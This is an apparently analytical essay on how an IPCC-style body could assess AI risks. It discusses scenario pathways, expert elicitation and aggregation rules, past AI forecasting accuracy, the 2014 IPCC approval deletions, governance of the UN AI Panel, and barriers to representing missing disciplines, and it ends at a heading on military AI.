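Climate researchers deal with unpredictable human decisions by agreeing on what to assume. The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five accounts of how the world might develop this century, covering a turn to sustainability, a middle road, rivalry between regions, deep inequality, and rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Each combines a story with figures for population, education, income and urban growth. The population in 2100 is about 7 billion in the sustainability pathway and more than 12 billion in the regional rivalry pathway.

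Demographers and economists project figures such as population and income for a given pathway, and integrated modellers calculate the energy use and emissions that could follow. Climate scientists run their models on those emissions. A health researcher who studies deaths from heat then combines the resulting temperatures with the population and incomes from the same pathway. She can compare her results with those of an agronomist she has never met, because both have assumed the same pathway.

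The pathways have no probabilities attached, which avoids a dispute over how likely each one is but leaves readers to guess. Many researchers presented a scenario with very high emissions as business as usual, though its designers had not offered it as a forecast. The pathways also took about a decade to develop, so a body assessing AI risks would have to accept rougher ones and revise them every year.

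Some AI scenarios already exist. The OECD has set out four trajectories to 2030, in which progress in AI stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, went a step further and asked people from several fields to forecast the American economy under the same three scenarios for AI in 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
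- **Moderate:** AI handles almost all such jobs up to five days long, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts). The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, which has the same title, gives the economists' answers. On average, they put the chance of the rapid scenario at 14%. Their median forecast for that scenario was economic growth of 3.5% a year by 2050, with 55% of adults in the labour force, compared with 62.6% in 2025. They were much less sure of these numbers than of their forecasts that assumed no particular scenario, and their 80% range for growth ran from 1% to 7%.

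Karger and colleagues asked all the experts about the same scenarios, so they could trace most of the long-run disagreement to differing views of AI's economic effects rather than of how fast AI advances. This suggests that an organiser would resolve more of the disagreement by adding another person who studies how firms adopt technology than by adding another machine-learning expert.

The three scenarios would need changes before an assessment could use them. Even the slow one assumes considerable progress, so none of them covers the possibility that AI stalls, as the OECD's set does. They also describe only what AI can do, whereas the climate pathways start from people and institutions. An AI set should vary those too, at least by having firms adopt AI quickly in one version and slowly in another. A labour economist would get very different results from the two versions, though a microbiologist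 studying misuse would not.

### Asking experts formally

Some questions have neither a usable model nor data. The IPCC's high-end estimate of sea-level rise in 2021, the one that had been missing in 2007, drew partly on an expert elicitation, a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. The details vary, but a sound procedure has about five steps:

1. Choose experts for each link in the causal chain, and record their fields and employers.
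2. Train them on practice questions with known answers. People asked for a range that they are 90% sure of usually give one that is too narrow, and they improve once they have seen themselves miss.
3. Word each question so that people who disagree now would later agree on who was right.
4. Collect private estimates with reasons, let the group discuss the reasons, and collect private estimates again.
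5. Combine the answers by a rule chosen in advance, and publish the spread as well as the result.

Step 3 takes more care than it seems to. We can check a forecast of the cybercrime losses that a named agency will report for 2028, but not an answer to "Will AI make cybercrime worse?" The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, had trouble with the wording of an early scenario question. It asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match to events, then reported the answers as if they were each scenario's probability. A panellist who was certain that a quarter of the panel would pick "rapid" would have answered 25%, even if they gave that scenario no chance of winning. Readers pointed this out under *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's launch post, and the institute corrected its report.

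Step 1 is hard for AI because the right people are scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed whom to ask. Experts who know both a field such as biology and how AI systems work give the most valid answers, but they are few. Superforecasters are easier to find, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a given model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some researchers have language models play the experts. This is cheap, and some simulated estimates track human ones closely, but it means asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. It also adds no new discipline to the panel, since the models' answers depend on their training data.

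### How the mix of fields changes the answer

Suppose organisers ask three people for the chance that an AI-assisted attack with a pathogen kills more than 100 people by 2035. A security scholar says 1%, a microbiologist 10% and a machine-learning researcher 40%. (The numbers are invented, and in reality any of the three might be the most worried.)

The three probabilities, 1%, 10% and 40%, have a mean of 17% and a median of 10%. Statisticians often prefer the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are about 0.010, 0.111 and 0.667, and the cube root of their product is 0.091, which is equivalent to a probability of about 8%. A ministry that multiplies the probability by the expected deaths would therefore get a figure about twice as high using the mean as using the geometric mean of the odds.

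Extreme answers also affect some rules more than others. If the security scholar had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the mean and median would hardly move, but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 8% to 2%. An organiser who saw the answers before picking a rule could pick the one that gave their preferred result.

Now let ten people answer, with everybody in a field giving the same number as before:

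| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person from each field | 17% | 10% | 8% |
| Eight machine-learning researchers and one from each other field | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Eight security scholars and one from each other field | 6% | 1% | 2% |

The median has gone from 1% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind. Organisers can prevent this by combining the answers within each field first and then across fields, which always gives the top row. But this method gives a lone security scholar as much weight as eight machine-learning researchers, and it assumes that each field knows as much as the others about the whole question. Asking people mainly about the link they study is usually better. The security scholar would estimate how many people will try, and the microbiologist would estimate how many of those will succeed.

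Real fields are less uniform than this. Karger and colleagues found that differences between their groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group, so a different mix would have changed their economic forecasts only slightly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An assessment that printed only the average of the experts' best guesses would leave out both.

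### How past forecasts fared

The groups differed more in their forecasts of AI progress itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and by 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results AI went on to achieve on four benchmarks, and domain experts 24.6%. For a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. The four errors were not independent, because the same burst of progress lay behind all of them. But they were large, and a panel of superforecasters alone would have made larger ones than a panel that included domain experts.

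The two groups overestimated progress in climate technology, however. They expected machines to capture between 0.3 and 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the true amount was 0.01 million. Because forecasters overestimate some technologies and underestimate others, assessors cannot correct the figures by raising them all.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of all the answers improved accuracy by about one standard deviation but still did not clearly beat the trend. An assessment that prints expert forecasts should show the trend line beside them and ask the experts to explain any difference.

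More recent forecasts about AI have also been too low. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel expected the best AI system to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, which is less dramatic than the percentage suggests.

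In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest programming task that an AI system would complete four times out of five by the end of the year. The length of a task is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured one model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

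The superforecasters are no longer consistently more sceptical than the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive this century. If it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The demanding definition required AI to outdo top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The technology would count as having arrived once most of the panel agreed that it had, so the outcome depends partly on who is on the panel.

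Giving more weight to people who have been right before may help with forecasting next year's benchmarks, but it doesn't help with the largest risks. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on threats to humanity by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later survey that asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population. Past scores give almost no grounds for preferring one person's answer to such a question over another's, so an assessment should publish the full range of answers and the reasons for them.

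### Many risk models and one body to compare them

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop that was mainly about models of catastrophic misuse and loss of control. These models break a harm into steps, give each step a probability from tests, incidents or expert judgement, and calculate the overall risk. The paper compares two designs, one in which modellers follow particular attack scenarios step by step and one in which they use a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each factor changes the probability of others. Different co-authors had led the work on each design, so outsiders should repeat the comparison.

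Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is seldom justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. But five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, and ten inputs have 45, so a detailed model can require more guesses about relationships than anyone can defend. The participants doubted that extra detail was worth adding while the data are so poor.

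They also saw no way to check a whole model against events, because the catastrophes have not happened and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can instead check single links in a model. For example, the trial of novices could test a model's figure for how much AI helps in the laboratory.

The participants increasingly agreed that the field needs several models instead of one. If models built on different assumptions produce similar results, readers can trust those results more. If the results differ, the difference shows which assumption matters. Two models may also produce different estimates of the expected damage but the same top-ranked safeguard, which may be all a government needs to know.

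Someone then has to compare the models, and the workshop participants liked the idea of a body like the IPCC, which would synthesise independently built models and give governments one overall account. But they thought the IPCC's need for consensus had exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates, and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. The 2007 sea-level estimate supports this criticism, although the IPCC's central temperature projections have held up well. A body for AI would face similar pressure from developers with a lot of money at stake. Broad participation would make it more legitimate but give developers more chances to weaken the text, and the workshop did not find a way to avoid this trade-off.

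The UN Panel could take on the task, but it would have few models to compare, and the people building them come from a narrow range of fields. The 22 participants came from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and AI governance. None were biologists, though biological weapons were among the risks they discussed.

The Panel would also need to take care over how it collected results. For its 2022 mitigation report, the IPCC gathered scenarios in a database, using a template from the integrated modellers' own consortium. Critics cited by Gusheva and colleagues say that researchers whose models reported different variables had trouble submitting anything. If an AI template had a field for computing power but none for how quickly hospitals detect an outbreak, it would shut out epidemiologists in the same way.

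## Review by experts and approval by governments

The IPCC asks outsiders to look for mistakes once its authors have settled their estimates and wording. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) describes three rounds of review. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last. Governments then meet the authors and go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line.

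### The review rounds

For the IPCC's 2014 report on mitigation, experts and governments submitted more than 38,000 comments, or about 2,400 for each of the 16 chapters. Some comments challenged findings, and others raised minor editorial points. For example, one reviewer warned in the published comments that the abbreviation FOLU (forestry and other land use) is easy to confuse with AFOLU, which adds agriculture, "especially when spoken out loud".

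Review is an easy way to bring in a missing discipline, since an epidemiologist who can't spend three years writing an assessment may well have an afternoon to comment on it. But reviewers choose what they read, so a chapter can attract thousands of comments from its authors' own field and none from the missing one. Organisers could invite at least two reviewers for every row of the coverage grid and record each reviewer's field, so that they notice gaps before the review round closes.

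Handling review comments would be manageable for an AI body. If the UN Panel received a tenth as many comments and spent ten minutes on each, it would need about 630 hours, or 16 hours per member. An annual report has room for one round of review, but probably not three.

### Approval line by line

Governments "accept" an IPCC working group's full report as a whole, but they "approve" its summary sentence by sentence. In April 2014, delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin for six days to approve the mitigation summary. They proposed changes, the coordinating lead authors responded, and small groups reworded the hardest passages. The economist Charles Kolstad, one of the authors, says that "any diplomat can veto any sentence" (Howard 2014, *Data Deleted From UN Climate Report Highlight Controversies*).

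The authors also have a veto and, as Bommasani notes, can refuse any change that misrepresents the science. A government can therefore remove a true statement much more easily than it can insert a false one, so readers of an approved summary should look for omissions before errors.

Bargaining over the wording can make a summary vaguer or more precise. According to the Berlin draft, people had emitted about 1,100 of 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in the last 40 years. China questioned the authors' high confidence in this, and the final text gives only "about half". The draft also attributed about 75% of the recent growth in emissions to energy supply and industry. Saudi Arabia objected to the focus on those two sectors, and after negotiation the summary gave separate figures for energy supply (47%), industry (30%), transport (11%) and buildings (3%).

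Governments find it hard to disown a text they have approved. Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) write in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that negotiators in the UN climate talks usually don't question the approved view. If a minister claims that the science is unsettled, an opponent can reply that the minister's own delegation agreed to the sentence. Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC contributors for *A Model at its Limits* and concluded that this consensus with governments is arguably a more significant achievement than the review of the science. But the nine were mostly senior scientists with long careers in the IPCC, so they had reason to think well of it.

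Approval doesn't guarantee governments' lasting support, however. In December 2018, two months after governments had approved the IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would not let the climate talks "welcome" it. The United States, the IPCC's largest funder, left the organisation in January 2026.

### What governments removed in 2014

The draft mitigation summary sorted countries into four income groups, which the World Bank had defined, and showed how much each group emitted. Delegates argued about this for three days without agreeing. Ottmar Edenhofer, the economist who co-chaired the session, then proposed deleting the disputed material. Earth Negotiations Bulletin records these cuts:

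- a figure on carbon dioxide emissions by region
- two figures on greenhouse gas emissions by income group, one of totals and one of trends
- a figure comparing the emissions that each income group produces with those from making the goods it consumes
- two paragraphs on regional and income-group patterns, and half of a third paragraph
- two references to the chapters that contain the income-group analysis

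Germany also wanted to restore a sentence from an earlier draft, which stated that ten countries produced about 70% of carbon dioxide emissions from fuel and industry. The delegates could not agree on that either.

The deleted graphs showed emissions rising fastest in upper-middle-income countries, a group that includes China. Developing countries feared that rich ones would use the graphs to reopen the question of who should pay for cutting emissions, according to Dialogue Earth's *IPCC author slams report especially summary*. David Victor, the political scientist who counted the IPCC's chapter heads, named Brazil, China, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia among the objectors.

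Some delegates objected on scientific as well as political grounds. They said that grouping countries by their income at a single point in time biases the results. If authors sort countries by income at the end of a period, the upper-middle group will include the formerly poor countries that grew fastest, and fast growth usually raises emissions. The group's emissions would then rise quickly partly because of how the authors chose its members. The authors replied that researchers widely use income groups, and that no other indicator they had assessed explained emissions as well. They also said that splitting countries only into developed and developing would hide how little the poorest countries emit.

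A second set of cuts affected the section on international cooperation. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter it was based on, wrote that governments removed almost 75% of the text in two hours because each deleted passage made some government uncomfortable. He called the result a summary by policymakers.

The full report kept all the deleted material. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) quotes Edenhofer's view that the approved summary "remains scientifically credible". Every sentence in the summary may be credible, but a finance minister who read nothing else would not have learned which countries' emissions were growing fastest.

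### What the authors made of it

Researchers who wrote the mitigation report gave their views in three articles in *Science* that July. Victor and his colleagues defended the country groups. Victor told Howard that he would ideally want a firmer separation between diplomats and scientists, but couldn't imagine governments agreeing to one. He suggested looking to national assessments for the most contentious subjects.

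Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended approval in *Political implications of data presentation*. They argued that approval gives governments part ownership of the summary, and that this distinguishes the IPCC from other producers of technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to discuss sensitive material earlier.

Victor doubted that earlier talks would have helped, because almost none of the 38,000 review comments had hinted at the dispute. This is a good reason not to rely on written review to reveal political objections, but it is weaker evidence against face-to-face talks, where governments might raise concerns that they would not put in writing. The disputed grouping was already visible in the draft, so a co-chair could have asked the likely objectors about it months ahead.

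Edenhofer and Jan Minx thought the IPCC's main problem was how it handles facts and values that are hard to separate. They proposed that future reports set out several perspectives on a policy question and analyse how past policies worked. In the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*, Edenhofer says the authors had tried to be explicit about their assumptions and that this approach "came under attack in Berlin".

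### Whether some disciplines are more exposed

The Berlin session gives some evidence on whether governments cut political science and economics more readily than physical findings:

| Passage in the draft | Main field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International cooperation | Political science, economics | Almost 75% of the text deleted |
| Emissions by income group | Economics | Figures and text deleted |
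| Emissions by region | Emissions accounting | Figure deleted |
| Total carbon dioxide since 1750 | Emissions accounting | Kept without the tonnages |
| Growth in emissions by sector | Emissions accounting | Kept with more detailed figures |

The regional figure showed only tonnes of carbon dioxide, but governments still removed it. They kept statements about total world emissions and about sectors. Their decisions seem to have depended more on whether a passage let readers compare countries, or touched on what governments owe each other, than on which discipline it came from.

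Political scientists and economists often write about those subjects, so their work is probably more exposed than physicists' work. But integrated assessment models, which are largely economic, are over-represented in the same summaries, partly because their global results don't single out any country.

Governments can also object to words long before the final session. Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025) reports a complaint by Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, about the meeting that agreed the outlines of the next reports. She said delegates had questioned, replaced or deleted terms such as "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" in working documents. These objections affect scientific as well as legal and political language, because atmospheric chemists need the term "fossil fuels" in their work.

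None of this shows how often governments deleted material from each discipline. The cuts in the table come from one session on one report, and people remember them because they caused a dispute. A fair test would compare the last draft with the approved text for all three working groups and record the discipline behind each sentence that governments removed or weakened.

A discipline with few authors has few people to defend its text at the approval session. John Broome, by then the only philosopher still involved, describes in The Philosophers' Magazine (2014) how he and the economists formed "a firm alliance" to defend their text. An organiser who sends only one political scientist to an approval session should at least make sure that the economists know why her paragraph matters.

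### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments also decide when the IPCC's reports come out. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, but by October 2026 governments had failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when the three working groups should publish. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* of April 2026 shows that governments settled this within two years in every earlier cycle. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, said such decisions usually take "a matter of minutes", according to the Reuters report *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026).

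The main question is whether all three reports must be ready by November 2028, when governments will review progress under the Paris Agreement. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists four options that emerged from the October meeting in Addis Ababa:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
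| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The physical-science report would be ready in time under all four options. Only the reports on impacts and mitigation, which contain most of the social science, might miss the review. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia, India and Russia, wanted both in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). This fits the idea that findings about costs and policies worry governments most. Another explanation is that the other two groups use the physical-science group's results, so that group has reported first in every cycle since 2001.

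Supporters of a later date say that scientists in poorer countries need more time to publish their research and review the drafts. Kenya's representative, Joyce Kimutai, told Reuters that a very quick process "wouldn't be inclusive". This concern is serious, and it also applies to disciplines that publish slowly. But the group of least developed countries wants the reports in 2028, and Zambia suggested meeting that date by giving developing countries more support and avoiding overlapping reviews. Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC at the University of Geneva, told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction" but that some of the comments on inclusivity were legitimate.

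Russia's economy ministry objected that timing the reports to suit UN negotiations could compromise the IPCC's independence. Joeri Rogelj, an IPCC author, replied that assessments are no use if policymakers don't have them in time. The dispute has lasted partly because both sides can claim to be defending the science.

In December 2026 governments agreed on a 2027 budget, so the authors can keep working. Down To Earth's *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (2026) reports that governments again put off a decision on the timetable, until a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. The IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, had wanted a decision by the end of 2026 because the competing schedules start to diverge in 2027.

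The UN Panel avoids this problem because the resolution that created it requires a report every year. A government that wanted to delay a report would have to reopen the resolution.

### How the two AI bodies settle their text

Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026, Tony Oweke argues that too much government involvement can damage an assessment's scientific credibility, but that governments may ignore the findings of experts who are completely isolated from them. The IPCC and IPBES deal with this by giving governments and experts separate tasks.

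According to Oweke, governments disagreed over how much of this to copy for the UN Panel. Developing countries wanted a loose link that let governments give guidance on administration and governance. They also wanted more say in who was nominated. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments passed a vague resolution because they couldn't agree on more detailed principles. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. The Panel has no such plenary, and its founding resolution contains no procedure for setting its working methods.

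The Panel's safeguards limit how much outsiders can change the text. For example, its members promise not to take instructions, and they don't need UN approval. But readers still can't tell how the 40 members decided what to include, because the members have not defined the "broad" agreement on which the report rests.

In July 2026 Tucker and colleagues argued that the Panel had not demonstrated its independence from companies or from states. They note that the report names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. They don't claim that anyone has captured the Panel, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it. Besides the declarations of interests that they want from members, they propose:

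- a published method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements
- summaries of meetings, and replies to comments from outside experts
- pooled funding, so that no donor's money pays for a particular report
- a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat

The last proposal matters because governments seem to have got the secretariat arrangement they had tried to avoid. Oweke writes that they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN bodies. Tucker and colleagues write that the secretariat is part of that office, which has its own policies to promote. Other UN bodies help, but staff who arrange meetings and edit drafts can influence a report without anyone instructing its authors.

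Tucker and colleagues also say it is unclear whether governments filter the Panel's findings, but the Panel's own account is fairly clear on this, since it rules out approval by the UN. Their strongest point is the missing method, because without it readers can't tell whether all 40 members support a finding or ten of them reluctantly let it through.

Even a Panel with perfect rules would have to make political choices. McNeil (2026) points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity involves political assumptions. He also criticises the Panel's idea of a UN-run Global AI Fund because it could leave poorer countries dependent on the companies that contribute to it. Government reviewers would probably have challenged that passage, and rightly, since the Panel isn't supposed to prescribe policy.

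The International AI Safety Report lets governments comment through its advisory panel, but leaves the decisions to the writers and the chair. Ireland's representative, who found the first report too negative, had no power to block it. This arrangement protects the text from cuts like those made in Berlin, but it puts a lot of trust in one chair. The team doesn't appear to have published the comments and its replies, as the IPCC does. Publishing them would let outsiders check whether the writers had ignored a sound objection from a labour economist or given in to a ministry.

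### The charge of groupthink

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market advocacy group, raises a different objection to copying the IPCC. *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, which it published after the Bletchley summit, cites critics who say that IPCC scientists feel pressure to conform, that sceptics are marginalised, and that governments fill author teams with people who share their views. The article adds that IPCC reports have drawn criticism for being too pessimistic.

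The IPCC has both overstated and understated risks, so its record doesn't support the idea that conformity always makes it too pessimistic. Its 2035 date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers was far too alarming, but its 2007 sea-level estimate left out some of the worst possibilities. Victor calls the IPCC "an inherently conservative body". Governments with opposing interests, including Saudi Arabia and small island states, must also agree on the text, and an exaggerated claim about oil would have trouble getting past Saudi Arabia. Governments nominate authors, but scientists on the bureau choose among the nominees, which limits governments' ability to pack the author teams.

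The charge is more convincing when it is made against small groups of authors. The few researchers who produce much of the modelling for the mitigation reports, for example, could share a blind spot without any pressure from above. Critics from other disciplines protect against this better than more reviewers from the same discipline, and so does having authors write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, as the IPCC advises.

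Bommasani, who admires the IPCC, sees a related problem in the search for consensus. It may push extreme possibilities out of the report, because authors can agree most easily on expected outcomes with numbers attached. AI experts disagree most about those extreme possibilities. An AI body that publishes only what everyone accepts could therefore leave out the risks that worry some of its members most, along with other members' reasons for dismissing them.

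### Consensus without governments, approval, or published dissent

Bommasani, writing before the UN Panel existed, proposes letting scientists form a consensus without governments. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to try a year-round working group, a special track for papers on AI policy, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He thinks the Safety Report should stick to summarising evidence.

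He suggests starting with narrow questions, such as which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, and whether a law should apply to every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in a former American executive order. He responds to the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by saying that climate scientists once did too, and that people can agree on how to measure something before they agree on the result.

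This could work well for the question about tests, because machine-learning researchers know best how a test score can be misleading. The question about the threshold is harder, because they can say how reliably computing power predicts what a model can do, but not how much harm follows. NeurIPS depends heavily on industry funding, which Bommasani acknowledges but thinks the conference can manage. There would also be no government that had committed itself to the result.

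Full government approval would solve that last problem, but it would have serious drawbacks. The obvious equivalent of the income-group figures is a chart showing which countries and companies control the most computing power. The Panel's report describes this power as concentrated in a handful of firms in a handful of countries. Under the IPCC's rules, any one of those countries could have that sentence deleted. The United States already opposes the Panel's existence, so it would have little reason to cooperate. A six-day session every year would also take time that the members need for the science.

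An AI body could get part of the benefit of government approval by having governments comment in writing on a near-final draft and publishing the comments and replies. Nobody would have a veto. At the next Global Dialogue, each government could state which main findings it accepts. A minister would find it awkward to dismiss a finding that her government had publicly accepted. No AI body has tried this, and some governments might not answer.

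Publishing dissents would be the easiest change to make. Courts have long printed minority opinions beside their judgments, and Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to present competing scientific views where its members disagree. A member might dissent for publicity or to protect an employer, and newspapers might then report an even split. Requiring dissents to cite evidence and fit on half a page would limit this. If a dissent also needs a second signature, members should be able to get it from outside the Panel, because the Panel's only economist might have no colleague able to judge her argument.

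The members could also vote privately on each main finding and publish the totals by discipline. If 36 of 40 members agreed that AI is destroying entry-level jobs, but the four who disagreed included everyone with training in labour markets, a finance minister would want to hear from those four before acting on the finding.

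## Why some fields stay under-represented, and what brings them in

Publishing dissents helps only the fields that already have somebody on the panel. To bring in a missing field, organisers first have to find out where it dropped out, which they can do by asking four questions in order:

| Question | How to check | Remedy if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Does the research exist? | Ask two or three outside specialists for the ten best works on the question | Pay for studies, or open up the data they need |
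| Were its authors chosen? | Compare the fields of applicants, appointees and lead authors | Reserve places, or recruit outside the normal round |
| Was its evidence admitted? | Look for the ten works in the reference list | Change the rules on sources, the working language or the mandate |
| Did its findings survive drafting? | Follow the field's main findings from the first draft to the summary | Give the field a lead author, and publish comments and dissents |

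An assessment team should find out whether a field has published research on a subject before recruiting a specialist from it, because if there is no research, a specialist can offer little beyond her opinions. People outside the team should do this check, since a team without a sociologist can't tell whether sociologists have written nothing on the subject or the team has missed their work.

Many fields lose useful evidence at more than one stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of a field's useful evidence gets through each of the four stages. Only 13% then reaches the reader. Fixing one stage completely would raise that to just 22%, so a remedy can work well and still have disappointing results.

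Callaghan and his colleagues blamed the IPCC's shortage of social science on the first stage. Nomination, source rules and government approval cause losses at the other three. Several other obstacles would remain even if all those rules were perfect.

### Money, speed and data

Companies pay for much of the research on AI. In his article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Tony Oweke argues that this skews the research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society. He doesn't quantify the skew. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the largest American cloud companies are on course for about $770 billion of capital spending in 2026, roughly five times the 2023 figure. Most of that buys data centres, not research, but a foundation that pays for a survey of Kenyan office workers still has far less money to spend.

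A field can stay under-represented even if no company suppresses its work. A firm that wants a better coding assistant will pay people to build and test one, but it has little reason to pay an anthropologist to spend a year with the workers who label its data.

Assessment bodies can make the imbalance between fields worse. In the 1990s, the IPCC's needs helped bring in money for reducing uncertainty about the physical climate, but much less for studying uncertainty about how people would behave.

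Some fields also need more time than AI developers allow them. The UN Panel describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye used AI to practise mathematics. An ordinary chatbot improved their practice results by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave guided hints improved them by 127%. But students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse in a later test without it. The Panel dates the experiment to 2025, but the researchers had released a working paper in 2024, so the AI system was at least 18 months old when the Panel reported in July 2026. At the rates the Panel cites, the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete would have grown between six and 23 times in that period.

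The result is probably still useful because it is mainly about students, who learn less when something else does their exercises. Assessors who get an old study from a slow field should ask whether it measured the AI system or the people using it, since findings about people tend to last longer.

Outside researchers also lack basic data from the companies. The Panel notes that OpenAI reports almost a billion weekly ChatGPT users and that several competitors report hundreds of millions, but that no company publishes a total that is comparable across platforms. An economist who wants to compare hiring in places with heavy and light AI use therefore can't easily find out which places those are. The Panel wants developers to give national statistics offices more access to their data while protecting users' privacy. This is sensible, since many of those offices already handle confidential records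 about people and firms.

### Time, credit and language

Hughes points out that people outside universities may not have time to learn how the IPCC's unpaid work is done. Reviewers submitted over 136,000 comments on the 2013–14 assessment reports, and the chapter teams had to answer each one in writing. With about 830 authors and review editors, that comes to roughly 160 comments each.

How much authors gain from the work depends on their field. In research on cutting emissions, being a lead author brings advantages in academic publishing, which then increase the author's influence in the IPCC. An energy modeller can therefore gain a lot from three years of unpaid work. A historian whose department judges its staff mainly on books probably gains much less, and a practising lawyer may lose income. Inviting all three on equal terms will tend to produce a team with more modellers.

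The UN Panel's terms raise the same problem. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, requires candidates to commit to meeting, drafting and reviewing. It encourages donors to offer travel support for participants from developing countries but mentions no fees or salaries for members.

Assessments that work in English keep out some disciplines as well as some countries. Physicists in most countries publish in English, but legal scholars and education researchers often write for readers at home. A Brazilian study of how teachers use chatbots may exist only in Portuguese, and an assessor who searches only in English may conclude that nobody has studied the subject. Language also affects who gets nominated, as IPBES found with its calls for experts. Paying a researcher to search in five or six languages would be a fairly cheap remedy. Machine translation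 could help with the first pass, but somebody who reads the language should check any study that supports a main finding.

### A small secretariat that depends on donors

A missing field is easier to overlook if nobody is responsible for checking which fields are missing. The IPCC's secretariat has 15 staff, and the working groups have their own support units to help with the reports. For the UN Panel, governments asked the Secretary-General to provide support "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations.

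The UN Panel's report lists nine people from the UN's technology office, including its head. Two work on fundraising and logistics, and three on communications. The helpers from outside that office came from other parts of the UN. No one is listed as finding experts or tracking which disciplines are missing. The secretariat acknowledges that the Panel could not have done its work without its donors.

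Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. This gives them a reason to prefer topics that donors like. The resolution requires contributions to be public, which helps, but a list of donors doesn't show which topics went without money. If the UN could afford only one more post, a good choice would be someone to keep the coverage grid and phone specialists.

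### The exclusion of military AI

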